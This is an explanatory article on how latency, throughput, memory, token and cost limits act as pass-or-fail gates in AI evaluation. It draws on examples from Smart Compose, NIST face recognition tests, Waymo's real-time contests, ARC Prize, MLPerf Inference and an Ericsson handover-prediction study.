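# Throughput and resource limits as a filter in the evaluation of AI systems

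## What a resource gate is and what it can limit

A resource gate is a pass-or-fail limit on the time, memory, hardware, energy or money that an AI system may use. The evaluator excludes every system that exceeds the limit and compares the performance of the rest, called the feasible set. Gates are needed because the most accurate system available is sometimes too slow for its users or too large for the device it must run on. Evaluators also set gates on the resources they will use for testing.

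Google's engineers had to work within a strict time limit when they built Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how a sentence might continue while the user is still typing. According to Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, at least 90 percent of requests had to finish within 60 milliseconds, because software stops feeling instant at a delay of about a tenth of a second. The team compared the LSTM, an older neural network design that carries a running summary of the text so far, with the Transformer, which looks back over all the earlier words at every step. The Transformers predicted email text better, but the larger of the two that the team timed took about four times as long per suggestion as the smaller LSTM, so the team decided against using Transformers. This choice lost little accuracy, since the smaller LSTM's suggestions matched what people actually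 wrote 67.0 percent of the time, against 67.7 percent for the larger Transformer.

### Optimise one measure, set thresholds for the others

A simple rule for such choices comes from Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for teams that build machine-learning products. The team picks one measure to make as good as possible, which Ng calls the optimizing metric. Every other measure becomes a "satisficing" metric, which only has to reach a threshold. With N criteria there are N−1 thresholds and one thing left to maximise. Ng's example has three classifiers and a team that regards anything up to 100 milliseconds as acceptable:

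| Classifier | Accuracy | Running time | Within 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80 ms | yes |
| B | 92% | 95 ms | yes |
| C | 95% | 1,500 ms | no |

C drops out, and B beats A on accuracy. Neither C's three extra points of accuracy nor A's 15-millisecond lead over B affects the result.

A team could instead combine both measures in one formula. Ng gives "Accuracy - 0.5*RunningTime" as an example and calls it unnatural, without working it through. Any of the three systems can win under this formula, depending on the choice of units, which has nothing to do with the product. With accuracy in percent and time in milliseconds, A wins with a score of 50. If time is in seconds instead, C wins with 94.25. If accuracy is also a fraction rather than a percentage, B wins. A team could fix this by working out how many points of accuracy a millisecond is worth, but few teams know that, while many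 know roughly when their users give up waiting.

The gate has its own weakness, because the winner now depends on the threshold. A would win with a limit of 90 milliseconds and C with a limit of 1,500. A gate also treats 1 millisecond and 99 milliseconds as equally good, which is wrong for any product where extra speed below the limit still has value.

Ng's rule also covers limits on things other than resources. He applies it to a device that wakes up when it hears a phrase like "Hey Siri". The goal is to minimise how often the device misses the phrase, subject to no more than one false alarm every 24 hours. A resource gate is the special case in which the threshold limits what the system consumes.

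A resource gate applies to the whole system, including the hardware and software that run the model. Singh, Pflueger and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*, cite measurements of one image-recognition model, ResNet-152, on one small Nvidia computer under five software frameworks. Latency ranged from 2.3 to 285 milliseconds, so the choice of framework could determine whether the model met Ng's 100-millisecond limit.

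A single current language model can also play both B and C. *ABACUS* (2026) compares several ways of running the same Qwen model, from Alibaba's family of open models. When the model reasoned at length before answering, it got 75.21 percent of the questions right and took an average of 116.9 seconds per question. With short answers, it was much faster but scored between 58.61 and 61.81 percent.

### The quantities that gates limit

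*Latency* is the time from an input to the usable output. In Smart Compose, it is the wait between a keystroke and a suggestion. Singh and colleagues warn that published "latency" figures may cover only the model's computation on one input, or may include time spent in a queue. End-to-end latency is the broadest measure and includes capture, preprocessing, the model's computation, postprocessing and transport. Language models produce their output in tokens, each a word or a piece of one, so engineers split latency into the wait for the first token and the gap between later ones. For chat, *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives typical limits of 500 milliseconds to 2 seconds for the first token and 50 to 100 milliseconds for each later one.

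*Throughput* is the number of inputs a system handles per unit of time. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) sent 64 requests per second to Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, and the server handled about 31 per second.

*Tail latency* is the latency that only a small share of requests exceed. In the same run, the median wait for the first token was 84 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile was 124, so about one request in a hundred waited longer than that. (Verma made a single run of 200 requests at each rate, which leaves very few requests in the tail.)

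*Memory footprint* is the memory a system occupies while it runs. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 14 gigabytes for the parameters alone. The footprint grows with use, because a language model stores intermediate results for every token in every open conversation. Verma loaded a 14-billion-parameter model onto a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory and found room for 245,088 tokens. He calculated, but did not test under load, that this is enough for 119 conversations of 2,048 tokens each, or for 7 of 32,768.

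A *token budget* is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a language model may read and write in one attempt at a task. If the budget is 1,000 tokens and the problem takes up 900, the model has 100 left for its answer.

### Why high throughput does not mean low latency

It is easy to assume that a system with high throughput must also be quick to answer. Batching shows why this is wrong. To produce a token, a GPU has to read all the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve many users at once. A server that groups requests into batches therefore gets far more done per second, while each user waits for the whole batch. Verma measured this on Qwen3-8B with one GPU:

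| Requests processed together | Output tokens per second | Latency | GPU cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139.6 | 1.83 s | $7.96 |
| 8 | 947 | 1.92 s | $1.17 |
| 32 | 3,377 | 2.13 s | $0.329 |
| 128 | 10,230 | 2.82 s | $0.109 |
| Continuous batching | 17,686 | 6.54 s | $0.063 |

Under continuous batching, the software admits new requests as old ones finish. From the top row to the bottom, throughput rose about 127 times and latency rose 3.6 times. The configuration with the best throughput has the worst latency in the table, and a limit of 3 seconds would exclude it. Because all the requests arrived together and Verma does not define the latency column further, the latencies are useful for comparing rows but not for predicting what users would see.

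*GPU-to-Grid* (2026) gives token throughput as the batch size divided by the time between tokens. If that time is a + c·b, where b is the batch size, a is the fixed time per step and c is the time each request adds, then throughput is b / (a + c·b). While b is small, a makes up most of the time between tokens, so doubling the batch nearly doubles throughput. As b grows, throughput levels off towards 1/c, but the time between tokens keeps rising linearly. *SLIM* (2026) reports this pattern in four language models, with throughput flattening well before the GPU ran out of memory while latency kept growing roughly linearly.

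A latency gate can sharply reduce throughput. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), a paper by Google engineers, describes an application whose developer required a 99th-percentile response time of at most 7 milliseconds. A GPU of the time could handle 36,465 inputs per second in batches of 64, but its 99th-percentile response time was 8.3 milliseconds. In batches of 16 it met the limit at 6.7 milliseconds and handled 13,461 inputs per second, 63 percent fewer.

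### Limits on the system and limits on the test

All the limits so far are system limits, meaning they follow from what the system is for. For example, a Smart Compose suggestion is useless if it arrives after the user has typed the words, however good it is. A system that exceeds a system limit cannot do its job as intended, even if it scores well on an untimed test.

A test budget caps the tokens, hours, runs, machines or money that one evaluation may use. It reflects how much the evaluator is willing to commit. When a system exhausts the budget, the test stops and nothing else happens.

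Verma, for example, gave Qwen3-8B the 1,319 problems in the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems, and varied only the maximum number of tokens the model could write per answer. The model scored 0.08 percent with a cap of 8 tokens, 51.55 percent with 256, 92.04 percent with 512 and 93.18 percent with 1,024. The cap of 8 cut off every answer, and the cap of 1,024 cut off 0.2 percent of them.

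Readers are unlikely to take the 8-token result as evidence that the model cannot do school maths, but the 256-token result is more likely to mislead them because it looks like a normal score for a mediocre model. That score is budget-censored, meaning that it was still rising when the budget ran out and is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Verma checks for this by measuring the share of answers that hit the cap, which was 59.2 percent at 256 tokens. The problem gets worse with models that reason at length before they answer. When Verma turned reasoning on and kept the total at 256 tokens, the model used the entire budget on reasoning, and accuracy was 8.4 percent.

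The number alone does not show which kind of limit the cap is. If a company ran this model in a product that cuts off every reply at 256 tokens, the cap would be a system limit, and 51.55 percent would be a fair estimate of the product's performance on such problems. The same figure is badly wrong as a measure of whether the model can solve them.

The two kinds of limit also cause different errors. A badly set system limit can reject a system that would have been fine or accept one that people cannot use. A test budget that is too small usually makes the system look less capable than it is. On a maths test, this is merely unfair to the model. When evaluators are checking for an ability they hope not to find, such as skill at breaking into computers, it gives them false reassurance.

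### Gate, score or reported number

An evaluator who has measured a resource does not have to turn it into a gate. Verma's comparison of three Qwen models on GSM8K shows how much depends on the use:

| Model | Accuracy | Output tokens per second | GPU cost per 1,000 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.99% | 13,106 | $0.0248 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.73% | 8,750 | $0.0323 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.53% | 2,236 | $0.1293 |

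Suppose the evaluator sets a gate at 5,000 tokens per second. The 32B model fails, and the 14B model wins on accuracy. If the evaluator makes cost part of the score by ranking models on dollars per correct answer, the 8B model wins, because its answers are cheap enough to offset its extra mistakes. Verma favours this approach.

An evaluator can also report the figures side by side and let readers choose. In this table, the 32B model is worse than the 14B on every column, though only slightly on accuracy. The other two models form the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, because neither is at least as good as the other on both accuracy and resource use. Reporting discards the least information, but it doesn't select a model, and readers still have to know what each figure leaves out. For example, the system that *ABACUS* introduces answers in 0.282 seconds on average, but that excludes one-off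 preparation by a larger reasoning model, which the paper reports separately and estimates at about 8,850 seconds for the full set of tasks.

Evaluators often combine these uses. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, a public benchmark of how fast hardware and software run AI models, has one column for the latency constraint and another for the performance metric. *Transferable Latency Prediction for Fast LLM Screening on Heterogeneous Edge Devices* (2026) describes a procedure that first removes candidates based on predicted latency, then weighs predicted latency against accuracy to choose among the rest.

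Whether a gate is a good idea depends on whether filtering first selects well and whether it removes evaluations that matter for safety. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of choosing AI models for a fixed physical platform, found that picking the top benchmark score without gates broke the latency limit in two of four deployment profiles, and concluded that "latency belongs in a gate, not a selection feature". Thorough tests often need a lot of time and compute, and safeguards such as a classifier that checks a model's outputs take time to run, so a limit that looks neutral can exclude both along with the slow systems.

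## Public tests and competitions that set limits

Organisers of public tests have to publish their limits so that entrants know what to build. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the self-driving car company Waymo and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation have all published theirs. Their time limits range from a tenth of a millisecond to twelve hours, and an entrant that exceeds one can lose anything from a prize to its whole score.

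### Face recognition at NIST

NIST runs a continuous test of face recognition software. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers. One track covers verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The software first extracts features from each photograph and stores them in a template, a block of data in a format the developer chooses. It then compares the two templates and returns a similarity score.

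*Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) allows 1,500 milliseconds to extract features from a 640-by-480-pixel image and 0.1 milliseconds to match two templates. Both limits apply to a single processor core, so a developer can't meet them by spreading the work over more cores. When the software receives several images of one person, the extraction limit grows in proportion to the number of images.

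NIST judges both times by the median, on the grounds that run times vary and it "cannot regulate the maximum value". This is a loose rule, since an algorithm that took 1,400 milliseconds on 51 percent of images and 20 seconds on the rest would pass. The same algorithm would fail a limit like Google's for Smart Compose, which covered 90 percent of requests. The median also doesn't limit NIST's total computing time, which depends on the mean.

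In June 2020, NIST raised the extraction limit from 1,000 to 1,500 milliseconds, and in March 2021 it cut the matching limit from 5 milliseconds to 0.1. The revision history records both changes without giving reasons. The second change hardly matters to someone waiting at a door, since it saves at most 4.9 milliseconds in a process that may take over a second and a half. It matters a great deal for bulk comparisons, because a billion of them on one core would take about 58 days at 5 milliseconds each and about 28 hours at 0.1.

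Both NIST and some users of the software make comparisons in bulk. The face recognition company TrueFace argued that fast comparison brings faster alerts in security applications, according to Biometric Update's *TrueFace jumps into top ten in genuine face biometric template matching time*. The 0.1-millisecond limit could therefore reflect either the speed that large-scale searches need or the time NIST has for testing.

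Grother and colleagues ask developers who cannot meet the matching limit to contact NIST, which leaves more room for discussion than automatic rejection. NIST reports accuracy mainly as curves that plot the two kinds of error against each other. It also publishes running times and template sizes, so developers can still get some recognition for being faster than the limit. TrueFace, for example, could advertise that it ranked seventh out of 199 algorithms on the time taken to compare two templates of the same person.

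These limits come from version 6.0 of the rules, dated April 2023. NIST has since renamed the test the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and states that its participation and submission procedures remain unchanged. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported new results from the test in March 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported that NIST suspended its face and iris tests until 8 September 2025 to update its computing infrastructure and add new datasets. If the new processors are faster, the 1,500-millisecond limit now allows more computation than it did in 2023.

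### Waymo's real-time challenges

In 2021 Waymo ran two contests for software that recognises vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. In *Real-time 3D Detection*, models received camera images and range images from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and had to draw a three-dimensional box around each object. In *Real-time 2D Detection*, they received only camera images and had to draw flat boxes. To be eligible for an award in either contest, a model had to take less than 70 milliseconds per frame on an Nvidia Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU. It could also use only sensor data recorded up to the moment of the frame, because a car on the road would not have later data.

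Entries slower than 70 milliseconds could not win an award but stayed on the leaderboard. Waymo ranked all entries by average precision, which falls when a model misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The 3D version also penalised boxes that faced the wrong way. Readers could compare the best entry overall with the best one under the limit to see how much the limit reduced accuracy.

The 3D contest also gave the title "Most Efficient Model" to the fastest model that scored above 70 on accuracy. This reversed the order of the two measures, making accuracy the satisficing metric, in Ng's terms, and latency the optimizing one. The winner could present at a workshop, but the title did not count as an award.

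The leading 2D entries show how much depends on which measure comes first. The team behind *2nd Place Solution for Waymo Open Dataset Challenge* reported 45.8 milliseconds per frame. An online summary of the paper compares it with four rivals but lists its latency as 4.58 milliseconds, a tenth of the figure in the abstract. Assuming that the rivals' latencies have the same error, the corrected figures are:

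| Entry | Accuracy (mean average precision) | Latency per frame |
|---|---|---|
| LeapMotor_Det | 70.41 | about 62 ms |
| YOLOR_TensorRT (second place) | 69.72 | 45.8 ms |
| YOLOR_P6_TRT | 69.56 | about 37 ms |
| dereyly_self_ensemble | 65.65 | about 69 ms |
| YOLO_v5 | 64.14 | about 38 ms |

All five were within the limit, one of them by only about a millisecond. LeapMotor_Det was the most accurate, with about 8 milliseconds to spare. A limit of 60 milliseconds would have excluded it, and the second-placed entry would have won. With a limit of 40 milliseconds, YOLOR_P6_TRT would have won. The top three differed by less than one point of accuracy, so a fairly small change in the limit could have changed the winner.

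Setting a minimum accuracy and then ranking by speed doesn't remove this problem. If Waymo had done this with a minimum of 69, YOLOR_P6_TRT would have come first and LeapMotor_Det third. With a minimum of 70, LeapMotor_Det would have won as the only entry left.

These comparisons treat the entries as fixed, but the teams built them for a limit of 70 milliseconds. The second-placed team combined several detectors to gain accuracy, then shortened the running time with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up trained models. With a limit of 60 milliseconds, LeapMotor's team might have made similar compromises and still won.

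Waymo no longer measures the latency of submissions, so it cannot enforce the 70-millisecond rule that is still on the contest pages. Both leaderboards remain open, but only for accuracy. Entrants can measure their model's speed themselves with tools that Waymo provides.

### The ARC Prize contest

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks built from problems that people can solve without special training but that have been hard for AI systems. In the first two versions, a system gets a few examples of grids changed by a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a contest with prize money on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and a separate leaderboard that also covers commercial models. The two have very different limits.

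For the 2025 contest, ARC Prize gave each entry a machine with four Nvidia L4 GPUs and no internet access. This was twice the compute of the year before, and ARC Prize valued it at about $50. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), by one group of entrants, describes the limit as 12 hours for 240 tasks, which is an average of three minutes per task.

The internet ban excluded the best-known AI systems, regardless of their speed or price. GPT, o3 and Claude were all ineligible because their developers offer them only over the internet. The ban was mainly meant to keep the test problems secret. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explains that the people who build a system must not know the problems in advance, and that a model running on another company's servers has to receive the problems there. Entrants could still use models that they could download and run offline.

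The grand prize required 85 percent accuracy at roughly $2.50 per task. The price condition made no practical difference, because $50 spread over 240 tasks is about 21 cents each. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 1,455 teams took part and the best entry scored 24 percent at 20 cents per task.

The limit also influenced which methods were worth trying. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis described two ways to use a language model to write programs that solve the puzzles. The model can keep writing new programs from scratch, or it can refine the ones it has. Trelis estimated that refinement becomes worthwhile only after hundreds or thousands of fresh attempts per task, more than a model with 4 billion parameters could produce on the contest machine in 12 hours. The contest results are therefore weak evidence of how well refinement would work with more time.

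In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a puzzle solver without a neural network that ran through all 240 tasks on the contest hardware in under five minutes. Finishing early earned no points, so they combined their solver with the winning system from 2025, which used much of the remaining time. The two systems together scored 31.53 percent on the Kaggle leaderboard.

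The 2026 contest is open until 2 November, and ARC Prize has kept the ban on internet access. For the ARC-AGI-3 track, entrants can choose between an ordinary processor and several Nvidia GPUs, the most powerful of which is an RTX 6000. An agent that doesn't finish its scorecard in time fails the whole run and gets no score for how well it was playing, whereas a slow entry in Waymo's contest still had a published accuracy score. To avoid this, ARC Prize advises entrants to keep the time limit for each game low. It also warns that a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, runs slowly on the RTX hardware, so an agent should use it only when necessary.

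### The $10,000 cap on the ARC Prize leaderboard

The leaderboard allows internet access and far more computing power. ARC Prize caps the cost of each evaluation run at $10,000. Outside developers who want a result verified must also provide a notebook that runs in under 12 hours, a limit that ARC Prize says is for reproducibility. The time limit only weakly restricts computing power, because the notebook can use rented machines elsewhere.

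In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on 100 tasks from ARC-AGI-1, and the cost cap kept the higher of its two scores from qualifying. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports both results. With 6 attempts at each task, the model scored 75.7 percent and qualified for first place. With 1,024 attempts at each task, it scored 87.5 percent but used about 172 times as much compute and went far over the cap. At the prices ARC Prize now uses, the runs cost $2,680 and $456,000.

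The 75.7 percent score was limited by the budget, since the same model did better with more compute. ARC Prize published both scores, so readers could see the difference.

Whether a run stays under the cap also depends on the token price used to calculate its cost. ARC Prize has revised its estimates for o3 twice, most recently to $80 per million tokens. One row in its table, for the smaller configuration on a different set of tasks, still works out at about $600 per million and seems to be left over from an earlier price list. At $600, the qualifying run would have cost about $20,000 and exceeded the cap, even though the model's answers and the amount of computing would have been the same.

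By 2026 some runs were reaching the spending cap. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of about $10,000. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts tasks that a model does not complete as wrong, so a model that reaches the cap can get the same score as one that plays badly to the end.

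In September 2026 ARC Prize published results that cost well over $10,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The results included these, with costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars:

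| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Provider Adapter harness: score | Standard harness: cost | Provider Adapter harness: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Every run in the table cost more than $10,000, which is still the limit for a single run under ARC Prize's testing policy. Days later, the leaderboard still had a note that it shows only systems costing less than that. Strictly enforcing the limit would have removed all of these scores.

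With the standard harness, the best result was also the cheapest, whereas o3 had scored higher with more spending. ARC Prize explains that the model solved games in fewer actions when it reasoned harder, which reduced the total number of tokens. A $30,000 cap would have allowed the 62.7 percent result and excluded the three weaker ones, so a cost limit does not always exclude the strongest version of a system.

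### Why organisers set limits

One reason to set a limit is to make a test match real use. This applies to Waymo's contests, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about a metre in 70 milliseconds, and a late detection leaves less room to brake. But Waymo does not explain why it set the limit at 70 milliseconds rather than 50 or 100, and it timed the models on a data-centre GPU. If the aim is to find out what would work in a car, Waymo should time the models on the computer in the car.

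NIST has been open about how hard it is to set time limits. In a message to developers about a fingerprint test, it admitted that it had printed three limits in microseconds instead of milliseconds. It added that even the corrected limits "may be aggressive" and asked developers what they should be, given the current and expected performance of their algorithms. A limit chosen this way reflects what the software can do, which may be quite different from what a police force or border agency needs.

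ARC Prize has a related argument for its contest limits: efficiency is part of what it wants to measure. Without a limit, ARC Prize argues, an entrant with a data centre could solve the original puzzles by brute force, searching through programs in a specially designed language until one fits. This is a good reason to have some limit, but it doesn't determine what the limit should be, and two of ARC Prize's own limits differ too much to both be estimates of what an efficient solver should spend. ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per task to solve ARC-AGI-1. The leaderboard's cap allowed o3 $100 per task, 20 times as much, on its 100 tasks, while the 2025 contest allowed about 21 cents per task on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

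Limits can also make a contest fairer to entrants with little money. A student and a large company get the same machine for the same number of hours, so neither can win by renting a bigger one. ARC Prize does not rely on this argument when it explains its limits, and the benefit would be only partial, since a limit on the final run does not restrict the work done before it. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* generated more than 2.3 million synthetic puzzles to train its model. A team from Nvidia, which makes the GPUs in the contest machine, won first place in 2025.

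The leaderboard's cost rules are harder on poorer entrants. When ARC Prize introduced the leaderboard, it set a cost limit of $10,000 but offered to reimburse only up to $2,500 of the cost of reproducing a high score. It said the gap would encourage entrants to make their code more efficient or pay the difference themselves. That difference could be as much as $7,500, which a company can cover far more easily than many students can.

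The remaining reason for limits is the organiser's own costs. ARC Prize states in its policy that, as a small nonprofit, it cannot test every system it is asked to. For an early ARC-AGI-3 contest, it limited each entry to 8 hours and less than $1,000 of spending on commercial models, and planned to score only about ten entries "due to capacity constraints". The Decoder reported that ARC Prize also planned to limit AI agents to five times the number of attempts that humans needed, because of cost.

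Limits of this kind are test budgets, even when the organiser words them as facts about the system. In its policy, ARC Prize describes the limit as its own ("We cap our evaluations at $10,000 USD per run"), but the note on its leaderboard refers to systems that "required less than $10,000 to run", as if the cost belonged to the system. That cost depends on how many tasks ARC Prize includes, which harness it uses and what the model's developer charges at the time. Testing the same system on half as many tasks would cost roughly half as much.

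It helps to ask whether a limit would change if the organiser had more money. A larger budget at Waymo would not give a car more time to brake. ARC Prize, however, could raise its cap as soon as a donor agreed to pay for longer runs, and a system previously too expensive to list would then qualify unchanged.

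## Setting the limit and measuring against it

Engineers can often work out a system limit from physical facts. Suppose a camera photographs parcels on a conveyor belt, and an arm 60 centimetres further along pushes some of them off. The belt moves at 2 metres per second, so a parcel reaches the arm 300 milliseconds after the photograph. If the arm needs 180 milliseconds to swing and the image takes 20 to reach the computer, the software has 100 milliseconds left.

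The arrival rate adds a second condition. If 20 parcels pass the camera every second, a new one arrives every 50 milliseconds. Software that takes 100 milliseconds per parcel and handles one at a time will fall further behind with each parcel, so it has to work on at least two at once. Little's law, a standard result about queues, gives the general relation:

requests in the system = arrival rate × time in the system

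All three quantities are long-run averages. Over T seconds, a system with arrival rate λ receives λT requests. If each stays for W seconds, they spend a total of λTW seconds in the system. Dividing by T gives the average number of requests present, λW. For the conveyor belt, that is 20 × 0.1 = 2 parcels.

The law can also turn a memory limit into a time limit. Verma calculated that one GPU had room for 119 conversations of 2,048 tokens. If 50 such requests arrive per second, the average request must finish within 119 / 50 = 2.38 seconds, or the memory will fill up. The same GPU has room for only 7 conversations of 32,768 tokens, so if each takes 10 seconds, the server can accept at most 0.7 requests per second. A system that meets these limits may still make some users wait far too long, because the law only covers averages.

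### Choosing a percentile

The evaluator also has to decide how many late answers to accept. Here are two invented systems with a limit of 100 milliseconds:

| System | Response times | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 ms for 98% of requests, 400 ms for 2% | 40 ms | 47 ms | 40 ms | 400 ms |
| Y | 80 ms for every request | 80 ms | 80 ms | 80 ms | 80 ms |

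X is twice as fast as Y at the median, the statistic NIST uses. X passes at the 95th percentile but fails at the 99th. Those are the only two options that AWS's *ModelLatencyThreshold* lists for setting a latency threshold in SageMaker, Amazon's service for running AI models, so X would pass or fail depending on which one the user picked.

The right percentile depends on how often people use the system and how much harm a late answer does. At 25 predictions per second, a system that is late 1 percent of the time is late once every four seconds. A task that needs many answers in a row is also more likely to hit a late one. If an AI agent calls a model 50 times and delays are independent, the chance that at least one call is slower than the 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent.

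### How many requests to measure

High percentiles take many measurements to estimate. If 1 percent of requests are late, about 13 percent of 200-request runs like Verma's will contain no late requests.

If the true share of late requests is p, the share in a sample of n requests has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). To keep the error below a margin m, the evaluator needs

n = z² · p(1 − p) / m²

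where z depends on the confidence level and is 2.576 for 99 percent. Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, used this formula to set the minimum number of queries for MLPerf Inference. They chose 99 percent confidence and a margin of one-twentieth of p. For the 99th percentile, p is 1 percent and m is 0.05 percentage points, which gives 262,742 queries.

With m = p/20, the formula becomes n = 400 · z² · (1 − p)/p. The 90th percentile needs 23,886 queries, and the 99.9th would need about 2.65 million.

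This margin is strict, and an evaluator who only wants to know whether a system is within its limit can often stop much earlier. If 459 requests in a row are on time, the evaluator can be 99 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent are late, because 0.99^459 is just under 0.01. Both calculations assume that late requests are independent, but in practice they come in clusters, for example when a queue builds up or a chip overheats. A test therefore needs more requests than the formula gives, spread over a longer period.

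### Hardware and load

A common mistake is to time a system on an otherwise idle machine. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, requests arrive at random and one server handles them in turn, with service times that vary at random. If the server can handle 100 requests per second and λ arrive per second, the average time in the system is 1 / (100 − λ) seconds. That is 10 milliseconds when the server is almost idle, 20 at 50 requests per second, 100 at 90 and 1,000 at 99. The 99th percentile is about 4.6 times the average, so a system could meet a 50-millisecond limit on 99% of requests when almost idle and miss it on most requests at 90 per second.

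The measurement also depends on the content of the requests. In a post about MLPerf Endpoints, a newer benchmark whose first results came out in November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) pointed out that AI agents carry a conversation history that grows with every turn. A test with short, unrelated requests would underestimate the memory and time such an agent needs.

MLPerf Inference deals with load by defining four scenarios. In the single-stream scenario, the next query arrives when the system finishes the last one. In the multistream scenario, a group of inputs arrives at fixed intervals, as from several cameras on a car. In the server scenario, queries arrive at random, and in the offline scenario all the data is available from the start. Entrants in the main division run equivalent versions of the same models, because the benchmark compares hardware and software. Accuracy is therefore a gate as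 well as latency, and in the server scenario entrants compete on queries per second. These were the server rules for the first round in 2019:

| Task | Minimum accuracy | Latency limit | Late answers allowed | Minimum queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, large model | 99% of 76.456% | 15 ms | 1% | 270,336 |
| Image classification, small model | 98% of 71.676% | 10 ms | 1% | 270,336 |
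| Object detection, large model | 99% of 0.20 (mean average precision) | 100 ms | 1% | 270,336 |
| Object detection, small model | 99% of 0.22 (mean average precision) | 10 ms | 1% | 270,336 |
| Translation | 99% of 23.9 (BLEU, a translation score) | 250 ms | 3% | about 90,000 |

The query counts are the formula's results, rounded up. Reddi and colleagues derived the latency limits from estimates of how much of a user's total wait the model could take up. They also considered what was feasible and consulted the benchmark's members, which include hardware vendors. Like NIST's limits, the latency limits partly reflect what the technology of the time could do.

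Measuring this carefully took a long time. Entrants had to report the worst of five server runs, and a single multistream run took 2.5 to 7 hours. MLCommons later shortened the tests. As of November 2024, its *Submission Guidelines* stated that single-stream, multistream and server tests use early stopping, which ends a run once there is enough data, and can finish in about 10 minutes. The single-stream minimum hardly changed, and in 2025 MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* still listed it as 1,024 queries and 60 seconds, judged at the 90th percentile.

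The suite now includes large language models, some with an "interactive" scenario that has stricter latency limits than the server one. NVIDIA reported these results from version 6.0, published in April 2026, in tokens per second:

| Model | Offline | Server | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,494,310 | 1,555,110 | 250,634 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,046,150 | 1,096,770 | 677,199 |

DeepSeek-R1's interactive throughput was a tenth of its offline throughput. The comparison is rough because the results come from several entries. GPT-OSS-120B's throughput was slightly higher in the server scenario than with no latency limit, which suggests that the setups differed.

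The interactive limit for DeepSeek-R1 was strict enough that MLCommons (2026) let entrants meet it with speculative decoding, in which a small add-on drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together. Entrants had to use the official add-on without retraining it and couldn't manipulate how often the model accepted the drafts. The accuracy metrics were the same as in the previous round's server test. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* covers the latest round, from September 2026, which included the first results from NVIDIA's Vera Rubin hardware.

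### The Ericsson handover study

In *Energy and Latency First*, Bothe, Saffar and Varshney (2026) of Ericsson applied a latency gate to models that predict handovers on mobile phones. A handover is the transfer of a moving phone's connection from one cell to the next. The phone measures signal strengths every 40 milliseconds, and in this study a handover begins when a neighbouring cell has been stronger than the current one by a set margin for 320 milliseconds. The models had to predict from the last eight measurements whether a handover would begin within the next 320 milliseconds, so that the network could prepare.

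A prediction that takes longer than 40 milliseconds is useless because the next measurement has already replaced it. The true limit is a little lower because the phone also needs time to take the measurement and act on the prediction. The team left these steps out because they take the same time with every model. It timed the whole prediction pipeline, including data preparation, and compared the 99th-percentile time with the limit.

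The data came from a simulation of 100 phones in traffic in Santa Clara, California, with 596 handovers in 100 seconds. The team compared eight models, including LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, and two neural networks, CNN-1D and the Transformer. It also included two small neural networks, the Efficient-HO models, to see how far it could reduce model size. F1 is an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed handovers and false alarms.

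| Model | F1 | 99th-percentile latency | Energy per prediction, continuous | Energy per prediction, with pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.974 | 0.381 ms | 1,473 µJ | 4,947 µJ |
| CNN-1D | 0.914 | 1.095 ms | 15,316 µJ | 16,181 µJ |
| Efficient-HO-v2 | 0.899 | 1.388 ms | 19,940 µJ | 20,285 µJ |
| MiniRocket | 0.872 | 1.472 ms | 39,596 µJ | 44,611 µJ |
| Transformer | 0.870 | 0.899 ms | 10,643 µJ | 14,635 µJ |
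| LSTM | 0.785 | 0.725 ms | 9,483 µJ | 11,723 µJ |
| Efficient-HO | 0.537 | 0.755 ms | 8,825 µJ | 11,069 µJ |
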